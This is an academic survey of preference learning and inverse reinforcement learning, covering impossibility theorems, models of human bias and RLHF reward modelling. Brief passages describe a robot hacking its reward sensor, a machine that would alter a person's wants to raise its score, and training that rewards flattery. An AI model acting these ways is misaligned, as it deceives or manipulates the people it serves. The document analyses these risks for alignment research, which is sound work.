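A language model's beliefs may not last beyond a single conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the intentional stance can be much harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes the models' beliefs and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder found that models' answers varied even when the case stayed the same. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times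 after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

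## Why behaviour does not reveal what an irrational agent wants

A utility function can predict an agent's choices and still be wrong about what the agent wants. Two explanations can fit everything a person has done so far. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong showed that observing behaviour isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

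### Planners and reward functions

In their model, a person moves between states by taking actions. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. Her policy, π, gives one action for each state. A state can include the whole past, so her behaviour can depend on anything that has happened to her.

Something has to turn what she wants into what she does, and Mindermann and Armstrong call it the planner, p. It is a function that takes a reward function as its input and returns a policy, so

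π = p(R).

A perfectly rational planner returns the best possible policy for each reward function. A human planner often returns a worse one, because it includes the person's biases, false beliefs, forgetfulness and limited foresight. Any pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function that produces a given policy is a *decomposition* of that policy.

The observer already knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, so the only task left is to find the right decomposition. When the woman plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100, the mistake produced by p could be either the plan or the choice on the day.

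### Any reward function fits any policy

Any reward function R, however absurd, can be made to fit any policy π. If the planner p returns π for every reward function, then p(R) = π, so p and R together fit the behaviour. We could say, for example, that the woman wants above all to be poor. The matching planner describes someone who would plan to wait for $110 and then take $100 no matter what she wanted.

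Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial. It resembles Dewey's, but Dewey assumed a perfect maximiser and adjusted the utility function to fit the behaviour, whereas here we choose the reward function first and adjust the planner. We can learn nothing about R from the policy, and can rule out only the planners that could never produce it.

We might hope to find the most probable reward function instead. To do that, we need to know how likely the behaviour is under each one:

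P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

P(p) is how plausible we find each planner before looking at the behaviour, and we can't compute the sum without it. Mindermann and Armstrong see this as a case of David Hume's claim that we can't work out what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

The problem also arises with ordinary planners, not just far-fetched ones that ignore what a person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet when she could have folded. She holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and a pair of tens, so Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That's unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently.

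Alice may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by his confidence. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and she is behaving sensibly under both. We could watch what a real Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but Mindermann and Armstrong reply that interpreting what we saw would already require assuming a great deal about how people think.

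### What acting on the wrong reward could cost

Suppose a machine decides each day, for ten days, whether to open a woman's curtains. She gains 1 point each day they are the way she likes them and loses 1 each day they aren't. The machine doesn't know which way she likes them. Its *regret* is the highest total she could have got minus the total she gets.

| Machine's plan | Regret if she likes them open | Regret if she likes them closed |
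|---|---|---|
| Open every day | 0 | 20 |
| Open on seven days | 6 | 14 |
| Open on five days | 10 | 10 |

The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. No plan can therefore guarantee a regret below 10, which is half the worst possible regret of 20.

The same argument works in general. For a reward function R, let M be the highest total the machine could achieve, m the lowest, and v what it gets by following its chosen policy. Its regret under R is M − v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine gets −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy under R. At least one of them must be half of this or more. If we pick the R with the largest gap between M and m, we get

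worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

Observing the person doesn't help the machine escape this bound, because both R and −R fit her behaviour when each is paired with a suitable planner. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which has reward. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state has the reward.

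The bound applies even to a machine that hedges as well as it can. A machine that picks one reward function and maximises it does worse if it picks the wrong one, as the first row of the table shows. But the bound describes the worst case, and a machine could be lucky. The bound also assumes that every reward function remains possible, and anyone who hopes to learn human preferences has to give up that assumption.

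The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who were studying machines with faulty reward signals. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot could distrust that reward and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the faulty one. Mindermann and Armstrong's version replaces the faulty sensor with the planner. A conference reviewer of their draft thought this substitution added little and urged them to emphasise their results about simplicity more.

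### Three simple but useless decompositions

One suggestion in the 2011 LessWrong argument was to favour simple utility functions. Mindermann and Armstrong apply this idea to whole decompositions, measuring the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three "degenerate" pairs are very simple compared with other pairs that fit the same policy.

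| Name | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π for every reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | She hates everything she does |

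The greedy pair uses the action-matching function, with a planner that looks only one step ahead. The anti-greedy pair reverses both the reward function and the planner. All three pairs produce the right policy, but they would be useless or harmful to a machine meant to help the person. Under the indifferent pair, nothing the machine does matters. Under the greedy pair, the machine has nothing to improve, because the person already gets the maximum reward at every step. Under the anti-greedy pair, the machine should stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

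An example with invented numbers shows why these pairs are so simple. Suppose that the shortest program for a person's policy is a billion bits long, that the instruction "run this planner on this reward function" takes 100 bits, and that turning a policy into any of the degenerate pairs takes 200. Adding the 100-bit instruction to any decomposition gives a program for the policy, so every decomposition must be at least a billion bits minus 100 long. The degenerate pairs need at most a billion bits plus 200, so they are within 300 bits of the shortest possible decomposition.

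A difference of 300 bits is tiny next to a billion, but in Solomonoff induction it changes the prior odds by a factor of 2^300. The proof therefore shows that a preference for simplicity can select the true pair only if that pair is within 300 bits of the shortest possible. It doesn't show that this preference would select a degenerate pair.

### Flipping both signs

Even if we exclude the degenerate pairs, the true pair has a close rival. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

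(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If (p, R) is the right account of a person, (−p, −R) fits her behaviour equally well, but under it she wants the opposite of what she really wants. The program for (−p, −R) is only a few symbols longer than the program for (p, R), because it only has to reverse the two signs.

Simplicity might still favour the true pair, which is shorter by those few symbols. If they take ten bits, the odds are about a thousand to one in its favour. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. Engineers often minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and in a language designed for that, the flipped pair might be shorter.

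One objection is that we could add two cancelling minus signs to any scientific theory, yet simplicity still seems to be a good guide in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers this with the example of general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but this doesn't matter, because we could use either to make predictions. It matters a great deal whether a machine adopts R or −R, because it will make the same predictions about the person with either one but try to do opposite things for her.

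### Is the reasonable decomposition more complicated?

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the degenerate and flipped pairs are simple. They also conjecture that any *reasonable* decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is more complicated than the degenerate ones, but their case for this is mostly informal.

Part of the argument is that a reasonable decomposition has to measure people's mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Suppose someone bids $30 for a box of chocolates after writing down 80, but $12 after writing down 20. Her policy contains both bids, but a reasonable decomposition also has to include what the chocolates are worth to her. If they're worth $20, she bid $10 too much after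 writing 80 and $8 too little after writing 20.

The decomposition must do this for every good and every irrelevant number, and must capture details such as the fact that anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this information, because she never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes the largest possible mistake every time under the anti-greedy pair.

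People also differ in what they judge to be a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that a reasonable decomposition contains information about the judge that isn't in the policy. They add that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one, though they accept that this isn't a proof.

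These arguments show that a reasonable decomposition is complicated, but simplicity counts against it only if it is more complicated than the policy. A person's policy is enormously complicated too, and it already includes every effect of anchoring on every bid. If the shortest way to compute the policy is to simulate a mind with certain wants and biases, a reasonable decomposition might be about as short as the policy, and simplicity could favour it.

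Mindermann and Armstrong answer that a reasonable pair must let us calculate both the policy and the size of each mistake. The pair therefore has to be longer, unless there is a simple way to get the mistakes from the policy, and nobody has found one. The reviewer who knew the theorem about faulty sensors said that assuming no simple way exists was a strong assumption the draft had not justified, but found the later explanation convincing. The assumption seems plausible, but nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to work from, so past failures to find a simple way are limited evidence for it.

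The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take the earlier agent that follows its ranking of twenty items on every pair except one. We could put the ranking in the reward function and the exception in the planner, so that the agent makes a mistake on that pair. Or we could put both in the reward function and give the agent a perfect planner, so that it wants the lower-ranked item when the other item in that pair is the alternative. Both descriptions are about the same length, so preferring short descriptions helps us find the exception but doesn't help us determine whether it is a mistake.

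### Other ways to measure simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. We could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true decomposition of a particular person's policy and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that their results fail in such a language. They prove the results for "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or reversing a sign, take only a few symbols. How to define a reasonable language is an old and unsolved problem. But we would have to know the true decomposition already to design a language around it, so such a language doesn't help us find it.

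We could also count the time a program takes to run. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the greedy planner can be nearly as quick as the indifferent planner if it can read the reward function's code. Otherwise, it has to check the reward of every available action, and each check runs the whole policy to see whether it would take that action. With fifty actions, the policy runs fifty times, while the indifferent planner ignores the reward and runs the policy once. A greedy planner that can read the code detects an action-matching function, runs the policy inside it once and takes the resulting action.

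Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. However, we could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion, including equally.

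### How people read one another's wants

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. If a friend runs for a bus and misses it, hardly anyone thinks she wanted to miss it. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. People can agree only because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make, and these assumptions can't all have come from watching behaviour. Using them feels easy, as recognising a face does, but it's very hard to write down how we do either.

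The reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are correct. These assumptions probably work well for missed buses, but people are more likely to disagree about the woman with the $100.

If we ask her what she wants, her answers are also part of her policy, so the theorem covers them too. If she says she wants the $110, she may be reporting what she wants or saying what she thinks a sensible person would say. We have to assume something about how her words relate to her wants before her answer can help.

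*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a system that learns about someone from an archive of their past. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions. Whatever the system does, its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help. Experiments, good reasons to exclude one of the worlds, or reliable statements of preference would help, but someone has to establish that the statements are reliable.

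### More environments and experiments

For a perfectly rational agent, observing more environments really does help. Even when we know the planner, a single environment usually leaves several reward functions possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes which ones. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add

Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ at the next state)

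to the reward, where β is the agent's discount factor. Each step's deduction for the next state cancels the bonus the agent gets on reaching it. The agent's expected total changes only by Φ of its starting state, whatever it does, so its behaviour stays the same.

The deduction depends on which state is likely to come next, so a change that cancels out in one environment may not cancel out in another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant from two sufficiently different environments, if the agent is noisily rational in a known way. For a perfectly rational agent, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a procedure in which the observer chooses the environments, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of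 states. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also recommends varied environments, because a reward function learned in one grid layout may fail in another.

All of these results rely on assumptions about the planner. If the planner is unknown, we can treat the environment as part of the state, so that the policy covers what the person would do in every environment. A planner that returns this policy for every reward function still fits the person's behaviour, whichever reward function we pair it with.

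Experiments can sometimes distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who repeatedly chose between options with unknown chances of success and learned from the results. The observer saw the choices but not the results, so it was hard to separate the user's bias from the state of the world.

Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, but the user notices only half of the good meals. To her, the chances look like 40 and 20 per cent. An unbiased user in a town where those were the real chances would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method can tell such users apart by their choices alone. In their simulations, several methods given up to 800 choices were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

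Confirmation bias, which makes a user reinterpret bad results from an option she already believes in, was easier to detect. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps returning to it after an unbiased one would have given up. Sixteen forced failures were enough to tell the two apart about 95 per cent of the time, if both kinds of user are equally common. The same test can't identify the user who misses half of the good meals, because she notices every bad one, just as an unbiased user would.

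Biechy and colleagues point out that real people wouldn't tolerate 16 failures in a row, and that systems should never fabricate results. Their guarantee also holds only for the users they assumed. Outside the simulation, someone might keep going back to a bad restaurant because she likes the owner. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knows how the person would respond to every experiment, and still can't tell whether she is loyal or mistaken. An experiment can distinguish the two only if we have already limited the possible planners and reward functions.

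### Adding assumptions about what counts as an error

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as an error. Noisy rationality is one, but they consider it too strong, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. A preference for simplicity is too weak. They hope a few modest assumptions between these extremes would let us learn the rest from data.

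Mindermann and Armstrong object to basing such an assumption on evolution. The idea is that many biases could be the best use of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments, so we could count them as rational there and work out the goals they served. They argue that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

The choice of assumptions also affects how much a machine may change the person it serves. Suppose that a person left alone scores 0.6 under her present reward function. If the machine made her want something very easy to get, she would score 1 under her new reward function and 0.598 under the old one. Suppose also that the machine assigns a 1 per cent chance to the view that whatever she ends up wanting is what counts. Changing her then has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598, or about 0.602. This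 is more than 0.6, so the machine changes her, even though it assigns a 99 per cent chance to the view that doing so overrides what she wants.

Later researchers have mostly accepted that some assumption is necessary and studied how accurate it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any model we use of how wants lead to behaviour will be partly wrong, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They work out which errors in the standard models still allow correct conclusions about the reward function.

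Recent methods rely on different assumptions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine examples from several imperfect people, but need to specify how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who is still learning a task, and assume that the learner's performance improves in a particular way over time. They prove that a method works in some settings and that none can in others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using a person's behaviour and known values to infer values that the person has never had occasion to show. This helps only if people's values are related in ways we understand.

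A normative assumption can be much simpler than the planner and reward function it selects. Armstrong's *normative assumptions need not be complex* gives an example in which an observer can read an agent's code. The observer looks for one component that turns histories into numbers and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the agent always acts by running the second component on the first, the observer takes the first to be its reward function. This short rule works for many agents whose planners and reward functions are far longer. However, no program can check every possible piece of code this way, and a programmer could deliberately hide the components.

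The rule would find nothing in a human brain, which has no such neatly separated parts. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated rule that includes a lot of knowledge about how people work, and would accept it failing on every other kind of agent. If Alice, the poker player, were a program, reading her code would also settle what she wants. She wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, and she wants Bob to win if she estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are bad. But we can read her code this way only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no such names.

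## Learning human preferences with a model of human error

An observer has to assume something about a person's mistakes to infer what she wants from what she does. Practical methods choose a planner, or a small family of planners, and look for the utility function that makes her choices most likely. Such a method can reach an answer despite the impossibility results, but the answer's accuracy depends on the assumed planner.

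### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, which MacDermott and colleagues used to score how goal-directed an agent is. It assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), so a higher β means she picks better options more reliably. To learn her preferences, we start from her known choices and solve for the utilities.

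*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives several reasons for the formula's popularity. For example, it can describe someone who has to spend effort to find out which option is best. It also simplifies the mathematics by making the relative chances of choosing two options independent of the other options. People don't always behave that way. The polite guest's choice between the small and medium slices of cake depends on whether there is a large one.

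With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) ÷ [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which AI companies use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to score each answer so that the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

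If people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, the gap between the two utilities must be log 3, or about 1.1. If they also choose B over C 75 per cent of the time, the gaps add up to log 9, so they should choose A over C 90 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts choices for pairs nobody has compared, and these predictions can be wrong.

### A repeated mistake can look like a preference

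Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices, unlike mistakes that always go the same way. Suppose a smoker wishes she could quit. Each cigarette gives her 4 points of pleasure at once and takes away 6 points through ill health ten days later, so it leaves her 2 points worse off. But when she decides whether to smoke, she divides later harms by 1 + 0.2t, like the woman with the $100. The 6 points shrink to 2, so the cigarette seems to be worth +2.

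With β at 1, she smokes on 88 per cent of occasions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers from this figure that a cigarette is worth 2 points more to her than no cigarette, when it is worth 2 points less. Watching her for longer makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The observer's model will also predict her smoking very well, so checking its predictions won't reveal the error.

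Other choices could reveal the problem. If someone asks her 30 days in advance whether she wants the cigarette, the pleasure is worth 4/7, or 0.57, and the harm 6/9, or 0.67, so she will refuse slightly more often than not. Discounting can explain why her preference reverses as the moment gets closer, but random mistakes can't.

### Modelling known biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and this kind of discounting to the noisy rationality formula. Its agents walk around a small map to find somewhere to eat. A "naive" agent sets off for a vegetarian café, doesn't foresee that the donut shop on the way will tempt it, and ends up eating donuts. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

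The observer doesn't know which kind of agent it is watching. It starts by treating a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the agent's route.

In one example, an agent ate at the donut chain on two trips and, on the third, took the long route to the café. A model without discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because someone avoiding temptation has a reason to take the long route.

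When 50 people were asked, 54 per cent inferred that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the split could be even, but the result suggests that many people don't simply count visits. In another experiment, 120 people had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew that it had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of its route. People without this background more often suggested that the agent preferred one branch of the donut chain or didn't know which places were open.

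These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They can't show that the inferences are correct, because the people were guessing too. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning the bias from data

A list of known biases will always be incomplete, and assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that attributes every mistake to discounting future rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

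"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" describes an attempt to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. To get round the impossibility results, the method assumes that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, and it makes one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer already knows what the person wants on 7,000 of 8,000 maps. In the other, the observer assumes that the person is nearly rational, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to the data.

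They tested both versions on twelve simulated people: one perfect planner, five with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy copy of each. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine earned by acting on what it had inferred.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume noisy rationality | Learn from known rewards | Learn from a near-rational start |
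|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Noisy planner | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Noisy, naive discounter | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 |
| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

Learning the planner gave the best averages, but the network could only approximate real planning, which greatly reduced its performance. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality. It beat both learning methods for all six people without noise, even though five of them were biased, but it earned only 9 per cent for the purely noisy person.

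They then dropped the near-rational start and let the network learn the planner and the rewards together. The machine earned less than 3 per cent of the maximum, yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-rational start. A model can therefore predict behaviour well in new situations and still be almost useless for working out what the person wants.

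### How a known bias can help

An irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer knows the bias. Suppose someone prefers A to B by either 1 or 2 points. A perfect chooser always takes A, so we can't learn the size of the gap from their choices. A noisy chooser with β at 1 takes A 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 2, so we can estimate the gap by counting how often they take A.

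In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved that in some cases a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while a noisy chooser's reveals it completely. They also simulated a driver with one of four reward functions merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. One who planned only three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

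They scored the observer by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that gives all four possible reward functions equal probability scores log 4, or 1.386. The observer learned almost nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, scoring 1.383. After watching the driver who planned three steps ahead, it scored 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they compared, at the right strength, revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did.

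The benefit disappears if the observer misunderstands the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she can't see the large one further away. The observer concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more to her.

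Modelling the right type of bias was often enough to learn preferences much better, even if the model got the bias's strength wrong. But the study used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that a test on real people would require knowing their true reward functions, which we could learn only by making the kind of assumption we wanted to test.

### When the assumed error is wrong

Any assumed planner will be partly wrong, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that few researchers had studied the consequences. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong an observer's inferred reward function can be when the assumed planner is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in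 the same order.

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the inferred utilities. If the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every gap between utilities comes out twice as large.

An error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can be disastrous. Suppose a person gains 900 points on entering a certain room and loses 1,000 when she leaves it one step later, while everything else is worth a point or less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900, so the two cancel and she has no reason to seek out the room or avoid it. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 counts the loss as 910 and expects someone with these rewards to avoid the room. Since she doesn't, the observer might infer that she gains 910 on entering. With that inferred reward and her real discount factor, each visit would be worth 10 points, more than anything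 else she could do, so a machine planning with those values would keep sending her there.

Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions can reach about 0.5, at which point they have almost nothing in common. The distance can be just as large if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. Small errors in recording the person's behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

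These are worst cases, and few people have wants like the ones in the example. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided we don't also rule out the true one. This may be why Chan and colleagues found that rough models of a bias worked well. Their observers chose from at most 64 reward functions, so most of the misleading ones were excluded.

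*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends basing error models on resource rationality instead, the idea that many biases come from making good use of limited time and attention. For example, relying on habit saves the effort of planning. We could then predict errors that nobody has yet catalogued, and give more weight to choices people made after long thought. We would still be assuming which choices count as mistakes, but resource rationality rules out a person who tries to do the opposite of what she wants, because that would waste her time and attention.

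### One utility function for many judges

RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people, who may disagree or judge by different criteria. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the data, such as who the judge is, what she was asked to look for and what mood she was in.

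When every pair of answers appears equally often, the fitted utilities provably rank the answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose three judges rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6, so the fitted utilities rank B first, even though three of the five judges prefer A to B.

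| Answer | Share of judges who prefer it to the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B gets the highest utility, even though most of the judges prefer A to B. Without C, A would win. The three judges who prefer A can also make it win by lying. If they report the ranking A, C, B, the average for B falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50 per cent, so A comes first.

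Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot helps students apply to university, and its developers ask users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility by reading about it, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour answers that omit it, so the fitted utility is lower for answers that mention it.

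If hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, the fitted utilities rank answers by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that otherwise no method using only comparisons can always recover that ranking. This applies to one inconsistent person as much as to a crowd, since one person's preferences can vary with mood, just as preferences vary between judges.

They address this by giving each answer a range of possible utilities, which is wide when judges seem to disagree about it. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. They then used pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score in 25 per cent of pairs. A model that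 learned a range, and scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so in 13 per cent, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these scores.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer by a list of numbers, so that its model can fit circular preferences. The model predicted human judgements better than Bradley–Terry on several benchmarks. But when the judges' preferences are circular, a developer can't tell from the model which answer to give.

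### What newer methods change

Recent work no longer treats all human errors as equally likely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a known bias explains the person's choice, and then

β = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))],

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose influence and k is how sharply it does so.

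With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a comparison with D at 0.9 has a β of 0.018, and one with D at 0.1 has a β of 0.982. Suppose three people make a biased choice and one person chooses correctly. With a fixed β, the biased choices outweigh the correct one by 3 to 1. If each biased choice instead has a β of 0.018 and the correct one has a β of 0.982, the correct choice initially has about 18 times as much influence as the other three together, provided both answers start with equal scores.

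The estimate depends on both the question and the answer a person chose, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps her full influence. Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, with three biased labels for every correct one. Language models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

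However, the biased labels were artificial, and the questions had right answers. For some biases, the researchers had to reverse the language model's verdicts, because it systematically mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. They found this out from 20 labelled examples of each bias. To label such examples for the woman with the $100, someone would first have to decide which of her choices was the mistake.

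Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people whose errors shrink with practice, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices eventually disappears, we can learn what she likes best by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. But they prove that we can't reliably learn how much she likes everything else, because once she has settled on thrillers, we can no longer tell from her choices whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them. If she instead keeps choosing somewhat randomly while her estimates of the films improve, we can learn how much more she likes one kind than another from how often she picks each.

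Small errors in a reward model matter more when developers train a language model to get high scores from it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the score as α × q + (1 − α) × s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is an irrelevant feature that judges reward, such as flattery. Training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(score ÷ λ), where a smaller λ means stronger training.

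Suppose α is 0.7, and a model is initially equally likely to give a plain answer, with q = 1 and s = 0, or a flattering one, with q = 0.6 and s = 1. The plain answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72. With λ at 1, the model still gives the flattering answer about half the time. With λ at 0.01, it gives that answer 88 per cent of the time, and average acceptability falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes learning what people reject instead of what they prefer, on the grounds that there are fewer things to rule out than to want. This might reduce flattery by AI, but people also make mistakes when they reject things. For example, a patient might reject an operation when told that 10 per cent of people die in surgery, but accept it when told that 90 per cent survive.

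### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

All of these methods assume that correcting for error leaves a set of preferences that a machine should satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects this assumption. A preference leaves out the person's reasons, and without them we can't tell how she would judge something new. People also seem to work out many of their preferences as they go, by weighing values such as honesty, beauty and health, and sometimes these values can't be put on one scale. For example, someone choosing where to live may be unable to rank a democracy where she is likely to be poor against a rich country where she would have no political freedom.

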